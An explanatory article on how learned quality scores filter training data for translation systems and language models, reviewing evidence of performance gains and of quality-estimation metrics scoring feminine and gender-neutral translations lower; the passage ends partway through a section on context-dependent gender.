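# Filtering training data by learned quality scores, and its effect on which groups remain in the data

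## What is learned quality filtering, and who uses it?

Developers use learned quality filtering to clean the text on which they train translation systems and language models. A trained model gives each text a numerical score, and the developers discard the texts that score too low. For translation systems, they filter parallel corpora, which are collections of sentences paired with their translations. For large language models (LLMs), they filter single-language text, mostly web pages, which makes up most of the training data.

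Developers want the score to measure quality, such as how accurate a translation is or how informative a page is. But a trained model's scores depend on the examples it learned from, and researchers have found that some models give systematically lower scores to feminine or gender-neutral wording, dialects, and text by or about certain groups. Filtering can then remove low-quality text but also change the corpus's coverage, meaning how fully it includes the forms, varieties, topics and people found in the language.

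### From hand-written rules to learned metrics

Much parallel text comes from the web. A crawler collects pages in several languages, and an alignment program matches sentences that are likely to be translations of each other. *There's no Data Like Better Data* (Peter, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) explains that the program sometimes pairs unrelated sentences. Even correctly paired sentences may be poor translations, and some are the output of other translation software. The statistical systems of earlier decades were less affected by these errors because they relied on relative frequencies, so common phrase pairs usually outweighed wrong ones. Neural networks memorise parts of their training data, so a few bad pairs can seriously harm their translations. Early versions of ParaCrawl, a large European collection of crawled parallel text, made neural systems worse when developers added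 them to the training data unfiltered.

The first remedy was a set of hand-written rules. Rikters (2018), in *Impact of Corpora Quality on Neural Machine Translation*, published scripts that delete a sentence pair if, for instance, both sides are identical, one side is in the wrong language, or more than half the characters are not letters. The scripts removed 85% of the about 1.3 million pairs in the English–Estonian part of ParaCrawl. The language check removed 22% of the corpus, and the check for identical sides removed another 19%. The scripts removed only 5 or 6% of the proceedings of the European Parliament, which professionals translate. Rules like these check only surface features, so a pair of fluent but unrelated sentences can pass them all.

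Noise detectors address that gap. The best known is Bicleaner, a product of the ParaCrawl project. *Bifixer and Bicleaner* (Ramírez-Sánchez, Zaragoza-Bernabeu et al., 2020) describes its three steps. First, a set of 37 rules gives obvious noise a score of 0. An optional character-level language model then does the same for text that is not fluent enough. Finally, a classifier scores every remaining pair between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). Only 27.2% of the pairs in the raw English–Portuguese crawl reached the classifier.

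How much data remains depends on the threshold, the score below which developers discard an item. ParaCrawl's official releases contain only pairs that score above 0.7, while other developers had reported better translation with 0.5. When Ramírez-Sánchez and colleagues tried both thresholds on four public English–Portuguese corpora, the classifier step removed an average of 22.9% of a corpus at 0.7 and 10.9% at 0.5. A later version, Bicleaner AI, replaces the original classifier with a neural network.

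A noise detector checks whether sentence A translates sentence B, and largely ignores how well. Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation against its source, without a human reference translation. QE metrics are one kind of learned metric, a trained model that gives a text or a translation a numerical quality score. Researchers developed them to grade the output of translation systems. Peter and colleagues instead used them to filter training data, and showed that systems could translate better after training on only the best-scoring half of an already cleaned corpus. They also found plain noise that the QE metrics missed. A raw crawl therefore still needs one of the older noise filters first, and current pipelines often use both.

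### How a QE filter works

Written as a formula, a QE metric is a function

QE(*s*, *h*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *h*) = *a*,

where *s* is the source sentence, *h* the translation, *a* the score and θ the set of numbers that training adjusts. The notation is that of Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*.

*CometKiwi* (2022), a metric from the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon and the translation company Unbabel, is one such function. The program joins source and translation into one sequence and passes it through a multilingual encoder, a neural network already trained on text in many languages, which turns words into lists of numbers. A small network on top converts those lists into a single score. This score is meaningless until the developers adjust θ to bring it close to the grades that people have given a set of translations. Peter and colleagues built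 their own metric similarly, using the ratings that the organisers of WMT, the field's yearly conference and competition, had collected from 2015 to 2020.

The finished metric thus predicts a human rater's score with moderate success. A filter applies its threshold to the scores of single sentences. For these, Peter and colleagues report a correlation between CometKiwi's scores and expert ratings of 0.43 for English to German and 0.51 for Chinese to English, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

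To filter a corpus, developers run the metric over every pair and discard those that score below the threshold. Scoring tens or hundreds of millions of pairs takes a lot of compute, so developers may take shortcuts. Peter and colleagues scored each pair only in the direction from English into the other language and used the same selection to train both directions, though they acknowledge that this may introduce a bias.

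Users of the metric have to choose their own threshold. Peter and colleagues set it wherever it would keep 50% of the data. The European project EuroLLM, which trains language models for the official languages of the European Union and eleven others, uses fixed thresholds, which are simpler. Martins, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *EuroLLM Multilingual Language Models for Europe*, dropped every pair that scored below 0.7 on the 2022 version of CometKiwi, or below 0.5 on Bicleaner (0.6 for Portuguese). *EuroLLM-22B* (February 2026), the report on the project's largest model, says the project used the same thresholds and applied them to document-length translations too.

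A flat threshold of 0.7 is stricter for some language pairs than for others if the metric's scale varies between pairs. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on another multilingual European model, the scores of the COMET QE model vary "drastically" with the source and target languages. TildeOpen's developers therefore set a separate threshold for each pair, 25% above the metric's average score on a standard set of translated sentences.

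Some developers also rank the data that passes the threshold. To train a translation model, Bouthors, Crego and Yvon (August 2026), in *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation*, filtered newly downloaded corpora with CometKiwi and an automatically computed threshold. They then ranked the remaining pairs by the squared CometKiwi score times an estimate of how hard the source sentence is to translate. They trained on only the top 10,000 pairs from each of 16 combinations of subject and language, so a pair could pass the threshold and still be excluded.

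### How a quality classifier works

A single-language web page has no source sentence to check it against, so developers use a quality classifier, a model that scores text by its likeness to examples labelled high quality. An older, related method uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given language model. The pipeline that produced the CCNet corpus, for example, used a small language model trained on Wikipedia for each language and removed pages whose perplexity was too high. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that such a filter mainly preserves text that, like Wikipedia, is third-person, neutral and semi-formal.

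A classifier needs labelled examples, which developers can choose by source. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the widely used classifier from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a benchmark for comparing training sets, takes its positive examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses for AI assistants, and from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The developers took questions from the forum with their top-voted answers. The negative examples are a random sample of web text. The developers train fastText, a small and fast text classifier, on both sets, then score the whole corpus and keep the top-scoring documents. The filter therefore favours documents that resemble clear answers to questions. A low score means only that a document resembles an ordinary web page, since nobody checked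 whether the negative examples were bad.

The other way is to have an LLM do the labelling. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the developers of FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), made a smaller educational version called FineWeb-Edu. They had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reprints the prompt with small changes. Under this prompt, a page's score is the sum of the points it earns. A page earns the first point for giving some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements. It can earn the second even if the writing is disorganised and incoherent, but the third requires text that is fit for educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula. The fifth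 is for pages "perfectly suited for teaching either at primary school or grade school".

Running a model of that size over the entire corpus would have taken too much computation, so the developers trained a much smaller one to imitate its grades. They used 410,000 of the labelled pages for training and held back 50,000 for checking. At a threshold of 3, the small model reached an F1 score of 82% measured against Llama's own grades. The F1 score combines the share of the model's selections that are right with the share of the right pages it finds. Scoring FineWeb took 6,000 hours of processor time on H100 chips, and the threshold of 3 kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, so a one-point difference on a scale that Llama applied to a prompt about schoolteaching determines whether some four trillion tokens are kept.

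Ziems and colleagues object to both ways of labelling. They argue that hand-written definitions of quality are brittle and may not fit what particular users need, and that a classifier can overfit to examples whose selection reflects the developers' values. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which scores web pages with ten fastText classifiers, six for quality and four for topic, uses "quality" to mean a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be in training. It calls this prediction a proxy for later benchmark results, not a property of the document.

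Quality labels made for English pages are also reused for other languages. The EuroLLM developers grade web pages in their other languages with EuroFilter, a multilingual model that they trained on FineWeb-Edu annotations translated from English. The grade of a Latvian or Maltese page therefore derives, through translation and another classifier, from grades that one LLM assigned using an English prompt. For EuroLLM-22B, the developers split the graded pages into three tiers, one for each phase of training, and use the highest-graded tier last, so a page with a middling grade is not necessarily removed.

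How much data to keep depends partly on the size of the training run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how developers trained a classifier on a judge model's keep-or-discard labels and used its scores to sort English web text into tiers. Training on the top three tiers worked best in their smallest test runs, while the top six worked best in the largest, presumably because a longer run on a narrow selection repeats the same pages too often. Given this trend, they kept the top nine tiers, or 45% of the web tokens, for the real model.

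### Keeping the best of many candidates

A threshold applies to each item separately, so any number of items can pass. In reranking, the developer has a model produce several candidate translations of one sentence and keeps only the one that a metric scores highest. Suppose two good translations of a sentence score 0.84 and 0.85. Both pass a threshold of 0.7, but reranking discards the first. If a metric consistently scores one kind of translation slightly higher, that difference can have no effect at a lenient threshold but determine which translation is kept in reranking whenever two candidates are otherwise equal.

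Google trained its January 2026 translation models partly on data selected this way. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers made up to 10,000 synthetic examples per language pair. They start from a million source texts and have the LLM Gemini 2.5 Flash translate each one twice, once with the most probable wording at every step and once with some randomness. They keep the sources for which the random version improves most on the other, according to the QE metric MetricX 24-QE, which runs from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). Gemini then produces 128 translations of each of these sources, and the developers use the same metric to select the best. MetricX is also one of several rewards in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises translating and training reinforces output that scores well. For some languages with little data, the team used human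 translations instead.

LLMs now also grade translations. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, published in October 2026, describes a corpus of about 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, made largely by machine-translating English documents. NVIDIA used only a small part of it for its own model. For twelve of the languages, one LLM, Gemma-4-31B-it, translates each document, compares the result with the source and scores it from 0 to 100. Translations that score at least 75 are kept. The model rewrites the others based on the errors it has listed and grades them again, and those that still fail are removed. NVIDIA concedes that a model grading its own translations may favour them. For the ten smaller languages, a separate system translates, Gemma only grades, and the threshold differs by language. Because of the rewriting step, a low score can change a text's wording as well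 as remove the text.

### Grammatical gender and three kinds of group

In languages with grammatical gender, such as Italian, Spanish or German, nouns and adjectives that refer to a person often take a different form for a woman and for a man. English mostly lacks this, so a translator out of English has to supply information that the source may not contain. Zaranis and colleagues use an example about the Ukrainian politician Yulia Tymoshenko, which shortens to "Tymoshenko has worked as an academic". Italian offers at least three versions:

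- feminine-inflected: *Tymoshenko ha lavorato come accademica*
- masculine-inflected: *Tymoshenko ha lavorato come accademico*
- gender-neutral: *Tymoshenko ha lavorato nel mondo accademico* ("in the academic world")

The final *-o* in the third version agrees with *mondo*, "world", and does not indicate the person's gender. The English sentence on its own does not specify that gender either (it is a "gender-ambiguous source"), so all three translations are acceptable. The first two are a minimal pair that differ only in the letter marking grammatical gender, so any gap between their scores must come from that letter. The neutral version also changes the wording, which makes a lower score harder to interpret. Zaranis and colleagues found that QE metrics tend to score the masculine version highest.

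*Accademica* is a linguistic form that refers to a member of a group. Such forms, text about a group, and text written by its members can easily occur separately. A male journalist's profile of a woman physicist, in English, is about a woman but may contain no feminine forms beyond "she" and "her". A woman's blog post on plumbing may not refer to any women. Dialect is mainly a matter of authorship, since it reflects who is writing, whatever the subject. A filter could penalize one of these without affecting the other two, so measuring its effect on one is poor evidence of its effect on the others.

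A gap in scores can also fade before it reaches a model. Imagine a corpus with 200 feminine-inflected and 800 masculine-inflected pairs, in which the feminine ones score 0.01 lower on average. If nearly all pairs score far above the threshold, almost nothing happens. If many lie close to it, the retention rate, the share of a group's items that survive the filter, might be 60% for the feminine pairs and 64% for the masculine. In general, a group that starts with a share *p* of the items ends with

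*p*′ = *p r*₁ / (*p r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *r*₂),

where *r*₁ is its own retention rate and *r*₂ that of everyone else. Here the feminine share falls from 20% to 19%. The count of feminine pairs falls much further, from 200 to 120, but most of that loss is the filter's general severity, which the masculine pairs suffer as well. Whether a system trained on the smaller corpus would write *accademica* any less often is not something the arithmetic can settle. For that, somebody has to train the system.

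## What does filtering by quality score gain?

To test whether a filter helps, researchers train the same model on different selections from one corpus and compare the results. They need a random selection of the same size as a control, because a smaller corpus usually makes a model worse. In most of these tests, filtering improves the results, sometimes by a wide margin.

### Translation systems trained on half the data

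Peter and colleagues ran the main early experiment. They started with already cleaned WMT training data pairing English with German (292.8 million sentence pairs), Chinese (55.2 million) and Japanese (33.9 million), and kept half of each corpus, selected in four ways: at random, with Bicleaner AI, with CometKiwi, and with their own metric, BLEURT-QE. For each translation direction, they then trained one model from scratch on each selected half and another on the full corpus.

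Their main measure was COMET22, a learned metric that compares a translation with the source and with a human reference translation. These are the scores on the 2023 WMT test:

| Direction | Random half | Full corpus | Bicleaner half | CometKiwi half | BLEURT-QE half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 80.8 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.5 |
| German to English | 83.5 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
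| English to Japanese | 80.7 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 84.0 |
| Japanese to English | 75.0 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| English to Chinese | 79.3 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Chinese to English | 74.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

Models trained on data selected by either QE filter scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher than models trained on the full corpus in all six translation directions. Keeping a random half of the corpus lowered the score in five of the six, so the gain comes from which pairs the filters kept. Bicleaner helped less. For German, at least, this was partly because much of the data came from ParaCrawl, whose developers had already run Bicleaner on it.

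The researchers also read English–German pairs on which the two kinds of filter disagreed. Bicleaner had kept many pairs with a single wrong detail, and BLEURT-QE discarded them. Travel websites, for example, use the same sentence for hundreds of cities, and an alignment program had matched "Flights from Tallinn to Stockholm" with a German sentence about flights from Tallinn to Friedrichshafen. BLEURT-QE also removed clumsy text that kept the structure of the original, and pairs that were merely about the same topic.

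BLEURT-QE did much worse on cruder errors. Peter and colleagues made 200,000 artificial examples of each of several kinds of noise, mixed them with the original pairs and set the threshold to keep half of the mixture. A perfect filter would have kept no noise. BLEURT-QE kept 48 to 64% of the untranslated pairs, in which one side is a copy of the other, and 44% of the pairs in the wrong language. Bicleaner removed all pairs of both kinds. BLEURT-QE is built on a multilingual network and cannot check which language a sentence is in.

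BLEURT-QE also discarded many Bible verses that Bicleaner kept. Peter and colleagues think this happened because the verses' archaic language differs so much from the sentences they trained the metric on. Many of these verses are presumably sound translations, in which case the filter removed them for their style rather than for errors.

The gains held for most kinds of text. When the researchers split the WMT tests into domains such as news, conversation and user reviews, the full corpus beat BLEURT-QE in only two cases, by 0.1 and 0.2 points. The exception was a set of conference talks on computational linguistics, where neither QE filter improved on the full corpus in four of the six directions, though the losses were small.

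### Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples

LLMs can already translate to some extent, so developers often only fine-tune them, which means continuing their training on a small set of examples. Developers can then discard a much larger share of the data. In *Improving Translation Quality by Selecting Better Data for LLM Fine-Tuning*, de Mello and Takada (2025) chose 10,000 pairs out of 440,000 from professional translations of Japanese Wikipedia articles about Kyoto. They compared five ways of choosing: at random, with CometKiwi, with a classifier that rates writing style, accuracy and educational value, and with two formulas based on word frequencies. They fine-tuned four open models of about 7 billion parameters on each selection and tested them on the 2024 WMT data.

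In English-to-Japanese translation, the CometKiwi selection gave the best results for all four models on both COMET and BLEU, an older measure that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. COMET rose from 0.781 with random selection to 0.797 with CometKiwi for Llama, and from 0.709 to 0.802 for Qwen.

The results in the other direction are less clear. CometKiwi again had the highest BLEU scores, but its COMET score for Gemma and Mistral was 0.776, against 0.810 for random selection. This contradicts the paper's claim that such selectors consistently perform best. The scores may be a mistake in the paper, because Gemma and Mistral have figures identical to the last decimal for both selections, which is very unlikely for two different models. Some figures also repeat in the English-to-Japanese results, though not those for CometKiwi or random selection. De Mello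 and Takada used one random seed throughout, so small differences could be chance.

Among the pairs that only CometKiwi had selected, the highest-ranked were complete, self-contained statements, such as "Buddhism was introduced to Japan in the early sixth century." The lowest-ranked included list entries and sentences that need context. Professionals had translated the whole corpus, so CometKiwi was probably ranking pairs by type of sentence as much as by translation quality.

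Other recent work also supports filtering. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model revised 320,000 translations in several steps. The developers kept only the 28,000 that had improved by at least half a point on MetricX, and they call this step critical to their results. For translation from English into African languages, *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) reports that QE filtering beat random selection in nearly all cases, though only moderately. Some proposed filters have no such support yet. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) compares scoring models for very large corpora but states that no system was trained on the data these models would select.

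### Language models trained on selected web text

Quality classifiers for single-language text can reduce the training data needed even further. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) continued training Meta's Llama 2 7B in Portuguese. They trained one version, Curió 7B, on 100 billion tokens of web text. They trained the other, Curió-Edu 7B, only on documents that a classifier had scored above 2.5 for educational or scientific content. These documents contained about 10 billion tokens, and the model trained on them twice. On a benchmark of more than 40 Portuguese tasks, Curió-Edu scored 37.57 and Curió 34.61, although Curió-Edu used only a fifth of the computation. Curió-Edu also scored 4.69 points higher than a model trained on a random 20 billion tokens, which took the same amount of computation.

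The benefit was uneven. Curió-Edu gained most in general knowledge (8.9 points) and exams (7.8), and almost nothing in text understanding and common sense. It gained only 3.8 points in mathematics, even though mathematics, like exams, is close to what the classifier selects. A model with 1.1 billion parameters scored slightly lower when trained on the selected data than on the full corpus (13.7 against 14.4). It lost 3.9 points in text understanding and 6.4 in ethics, but gained 8.3 on social media tasks. Almeida and colleagues suggest that losing diversity harms small models more.

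A filter also needs a good classifier. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) describes German models trained on web text filtered with classifiers built from translated examples. When the translations came from a small, weak system, the filtered model only matched an unfiltered one. Translations from a better, more expensive system led to a filtered model that outperformed the unfiltered one.

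In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public corpora. They measured quality with a classifier used for Google's PaLM and GLaM models, which scores pages by their similarity to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of a web corpus raised the average result on question-answering tests by 2.5%. Removing more than half of the corpus still raised it by 0.7%.

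The same filters made the models produce more toxic text. Longpre and colleagues gave each model two sets of prompts, one taken from web pages and one about gender, race and religion, and scored the replies with an automatic toxicity classifier. Their combined measure of toxicity rose by 7 to 11% when the quality filters removed low-scoring pages, and by about 10% when an inverse filter removed the highest-scoring 27% of the pages. Because toxicity rose in both cases, the researchers conclude that a single scale of quality cannot explain the result.

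Some of the increase in toxicity may be noise. At all but the mildest threshold, most of it comes from the prompts about gender, race and religion. On these, the unfiltered model scored 3.4 and the filtered models scored between 3.8 and 4.3, with margins of error of 0.6 to 0.8. Elsewhere in the paper, a model trained on the same unfiltered corpus scored 3.9.

### Judging a filter with a metric like itself

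Researchers often measure the success of a QE filter with another learned metric. Peter and colleagues avoided BLEURT as their main measure because BLEURT-QE is derived from it, but COMET22, which they used instead, is a close relative of CometKiwi. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. In symbols, the score of a translation becomes

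*a* = *M*(*s*, *T*<sub>*w*(*M*)</sub>(*s*), *r*),

where *M* is the metric, *s* the source sentence, *r* the human reference and *T* the translation system. The system's weights *w* depend on *M* because the developers used *M* to choose the training data. The system may have learned to translate better, or it may have picked up features that *M* scores highly and human readers do not value. The score *a* rises in either case.

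Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2B model on 80,000 pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or with one of three QE metrics (CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX). In English-to-Chinese translation, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. But the CometKiwi selection also beat the random one on every other measure and for every language pair tested. On BLEU, which doesn't use a trained model, it scored 26.2 for English to Chinese, against 21.7 for random selection. The other two selections each beat the random one on all but one measure. This is good evidence that filtering beats random selection, but because the metrics favored their own selections, the scores can't be used to tell which filter is best.

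The distortion is worse in reranking. In one common variant, the system keeps the candidate that agrees best with the rest, according to the metric. When Pombal and colleagues did this with COMET for English-to-Chinese translation, the COMET score rose by 1.2 points while BLEU fell by 4.3. At WMT in 2024, automatic metrics ranked a system that used COMET this way first in all eleven language pairs, but human judges did not. Evaluating with a different learned metric does not solve the problem, because most learned metrics have similar designs and training data.

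The full results of Peter and colleagues contain a possible case. On conference talks translated from English to Chinese, the system trained on the full corpus scored 84.2 on COMET22, the one trained on a random half scored 82.1, and both QE-filtered systems scored 84.1. These scores suggest that QE filtering made up for nearly all the harm of halving the data. On BLEU, the full-corpus system scored 52.5, the random-half system 47.6, and the QE-filtered systems 47.9 and 47.3, which suggests that filtering made up for almost none of it. BLEU is cruder and agrees less well with human raters, so the COMET22 scores may be more accurate, but no human raters graded these translations. On the 2023 WMT test, the BLEU scores mostly confirm the gains.

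### Losses that an average can hide

Even an independent measure usually gives one average, which can rise while results for part of the text get worse. Longpre and colleagues' quality filters raised the average but lowered the score for questions about books at all four thresholds, by 2.2% to 6.7%, with the largest loss under the strictest filter. The evidence is limited because the book questions come from a single dataset, but the result is surprising because the classifier rates books among the best text.

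Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, offer an explanation for results of this kind. An ideal classifier that separates a high-quality set from ordinary web text ranks a document *x* by the ratio

*p*<sub>HQ</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>LQ</sub>(*x*),

where the two terms are the document's probability in the high-quality set and on the web. Suppose one kind of text makes up 10% of both, and another makes up 1% of the high-quality set but only 0.1% of the web. The first has a ratio of 1 and the second a ratio of 10, so a strict filter keeps the second and discards the first, although the first is ten times as common in the set that defines quality.

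Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million parameters. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on school science questions. But for most choices of high-quality set, the models became worse at predicting that set's text once the filter was strict enough. The researchers then divided one such set into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering kept improving predictions for the top tenth but made those for the bottom tenth much worse. The researchers consider this useful because documents that resemble ordinary web pages are likely to be of lower quality, even though the bottom tenth is part of the set used as the example of good text.

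A low score can also reflect presentation more than content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had an LLM rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from a score of 2 or lower to one that passes the threshold of 3. A filter can therefore improve exam results and still discard useful pages because of their style.

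None of these training experiments reported results by group of people. Peter and colleagues broke down their results by text domain, de Mello and Takada by model and direction, and Almeida and colleagues by subject. Longpre and colleagues came closest, with prompts about gender, race and religion, but they averaged the replies into one figure.

Such averages could easily hide a loss for one group. Suppose 2% of the sentences in a test require a feminine form. If filtering raises the score of the other 98% by one point and lowers that of the 2% by ten, the average still rises by 0.78. The real drop would probably be much smaller than ten points, since writing *accademico* for *accademica* changes one letter in a sentence. If the test's metric also scores masculine forms higher, the mistake might not lower the score at all.

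## Do translation metrics score feminine and gender-neutral wording lower?

Most metrics that researchers have tested score feminine and gender-neutral wording lower, although the average gap is usually under 4% of the score. To measure the gap, researchers compare a metric's scores for masculine-inflected and feminine-inflected translations of the same source sentence. At ACL 2025, Zaranis and colleagues presented the broadest set of these tests, which covered 11 metrics, three datasets and eight target languages. Later tests cover newer metrics and many more occupations.

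### The test sentences

Two of the three datasets compare feminine with masculine wording. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) contains English sentences from Wikipedia with professional translations into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. In its "counterfactual" set, every sentence reveals the gender of the people it mentions. Annotators wrote a second version of each sentence with the gender reversed. In one, "her family" became "his family" and "nuns" became "monks". The translators edited the first translation to produce the second, which kept out differences unrelated to gender.

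The other part, the "contextual" set, has 1,100 sentences that each mention one person by profession. Only the preceding sentence reveals the person's gender. In one example, a librarian is run over by a car, and only the sentence before contains "him" and "he". Each sentence has a masculine and a feminine Spanish translation, here with *el bibliotecario* and *la bibliotecaria*. Half of the people are women and half are men, with the same mix of stereotypically female, stereotypically male and neutral jobs in each half. Without the preceding sentence, the source is gender-ambiguous and both translations are acceptable, so researchers can use the same sentences for two tests.

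GATE is a smaller alternative in Spanish, French and Italian. *GFG* (2024), a set of tasks on gender-fair Italian, describes it as a handmade test set in which no English source reveals anyone's gender. GATE centers on the "arbitrarily gender-marked entity", which *GATE X-E* (2024), a follow-up for translation into English, defines as a person whose gender is marked in the translation but not in the source. Zaranis and colleagues used the GATE sentences with exactly one such person. The third dataset, mGeNTE, contains gender-neutral translations.

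### When the source leaves the gender open

For an ambiguous source *s*, Zaranis and colleagues divide the score of the feminine translation *h*<sub>F</sub> by the score of the masculine one *h*<sub>M</sub>:

ratio = QE(*s*, *h*<sub>F</sub>) / QE(*s*, *h*<sub>M</sub>).

The ideal is 1, since both translations are acceptable. A ratio of 0.98 means that the feminine translation scores 2% lower.

They tested seven metrics trained for quality estimation: CometKiwi 2022, its two larger 2023 versions (XL and XXL), two sizes of the related metric xCOMET, and two sizes of Google's MetricX 23. They also prompted four LLMs, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, to rate each translation from 0 to 100. On MT-GenEval, masculine translations scored significantly higher than feminine ones for nearly every combination of metric and language. The exceptions were the two MetricX models in German,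 and MetricX came closest to equal scores overall. Larger models had larger gaps, within the CometKiwi family and among the three open LLMs. Results on GATE were similar.

In *FairQE*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer metrics as a baseline for their method of correcting the scores. The last two columns of the table are for LLMs prompted to list translation errors and their severity.

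| Language | CometKiwi 22 | CometKiwi 23 XL | MetricX 24 L | MetricX 24 XL | GPT-4.1-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.9832 | 0.9398 | 0.9804 | 0.9802 | 0.9737 | 0.9738 |
| French | 0.9783 | 0.9028 | 0.9714 | 0.9701 | 0.9658 | 0.9723 |
| Italian | 0.9791 | 0.9261 | 0.9782 | 0.9816 | 0.9695 | 0.9660 |
| Arabic | 0.9851 | 0.9841 | 0.9623 | 0.9943 | 0.9700 | 0.9767 |
| German | 0.9937 | 0.9906 | 0.9911 | 0.9986 | 0.9749 | 0.9772 |
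| Hindi | 0.9909 | 0.9840 | 0.9945 | 0.9989 | 0.9740 | 0.9762 |

All 36 ratios are below 1. The gap is nearly 10% for CometKiwi 23 XL in French but only 0.1% for MetricX 24 XL in Hindi. The two languages can't be compared directly, because the Spanish, French and Italian sentences come from GATE and the others from MT-GenEval. Linguists wrote the GATE sentences to test gender, which may make the gaps there larger. A stronger LLM narrowed the average gap only slightly, from 2.9% for GPT-4.1-mini to 2.6% for o3, OpenAI's larger reasoning model.

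At EuroLLM's threshold of 0.7 on CometKiwi 22, a gap of about 2% affects only a narrow band of scores. If every feminine French translation scored 0.9783 times as much as the masculine one, the filter would keep the masculine translation and drop the feminine one only when the masculine one scored between 0.700 and 0.716. With CometKiwi 23 XL's ratio, the band would extend to 0.775. The number of sentences in the band depends on the corpus. In one example from Zaranis and colleagues, a threshold of 0.8 would keep 75% of the masculine translations and 63% of the feminine ones.

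The ratios are also averages, and individual sentences vary widely around them. For CometKiwi 22 in Spanish, the average ratio is 0.983 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the feminine translation probably scored higher for many sentences.

### When the sentence reveals the gender

If the source contains "she" or "his", usually only one of the two translations is right, and a good metric should score that one higher. Zaranis and colleagues define the error rate ER(*S*) as the share of sources in a set *S* for which it does not. They count a tie as an error. They then compare sources about women, *S*<sup>F</sup>, with sources about men, *S*<sup>M</sup>:

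Φ = ER(*S*<sup>F</sup>) / ER(*S*<sup>M</sup>).

If Φ is 2, the metric makes twice as many errors on sentences about women as on sentences about men. Even a small, constant advantage for masculine wording can raise Φ above 1, because it favors the correct translation when the sentence is about a man and the incorrect one when it is about a woman.

On the counterfactual set, Φ was above 1 for ten of the eleven metrics, ranging from 1.13 for Mistral 7B to 1.81 for xCOMET XL. CometKiwi 22 had an error rate of 11% and a Φ of 1.70. The exception, CometKiwi 23 XXL, had the lowest error rate (7%) and a Φ of 0.87, but it still made significantly more errors on feminine sources in two of the eight languages. It also had the largest gap in the CometKiwi family on ambiguous sources, so its bias toward masculine forms seems to weaken when the sentence contains a clear gender cue.

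Some of these ratios come from very few errors. In German, Φ for CometKiwi 22 was 2.5, but Jang and colleagues found that this metric scored the right form higher in 99.2% of cases. Five errors against two would produce the same ratio. The metric was least reliable in Hindi, where it was right in only 55.3% of cases, close to chance, and its errors fell more often on sentences about men (Φ = 0.68). In Arabic, MetricX 24 L was right in only 34.1% of cases, while the larger MetricX 24 XL was right in 94.2%.

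The tests so far used human translations. Zaranis and colleagues also translated the counterfactual sources with Google Translate, and kept the pairs in which both translations had the correct gender and were of similar quality, about half of the total. All seven trained metrics made more errors on the feminine sources, with Φ between 1.17 and 1.96. CometKiwi 23 XXL, an exception in the earlier tests, rose from 0.87 to 1.62.

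A corpus filter, however, does not choose between a right and a wrong form. It scores the one translation that is in the corpus. For that purpose, a more useful comparison is between correct feminine pairs and correct masculine pairs:

QE(*s*<sub>F</sub>, *h*<sub>F</sub>) / QE(*s*<sub>M</sub>, *h*<sub>M</sub>).

The gap almost disappears when the source sentence specifies the gender. Averaged over the eight languages, this ratio lies between 0.988 and 1.003 for all eleven metrics, and it is 0.997 for CometKiwi 22. In single languages it ranges from 0.975 (xCOMET XL in Spanish) to 1.025 (CometKiwi 23 XXL in Arabic). For CometKiwi 22, the gap is 1.5% on ambiguous sources from the same dataset and zero on these in Arabic. It falls from 0.9% to 0.2% in Hindi, but only from 0.6% to 0.5% in German. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different sentences, but it suggests that a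 filter would treat "she" and "he" sentences nearly alike, and that the lower scores mostly affect feminine forms that the source sentence does not require.

### When the previous sentence reveals the gender

Such forms are common in ordinary text. An article may introduce a librarian as a woman and then just say "the librarian" in the next sentence, where *la bibliotecaria* is the only correct translation. A filter that scores one sentence at a time has no access to the earlier sentence, so it in effect treats the source as ambiguous.

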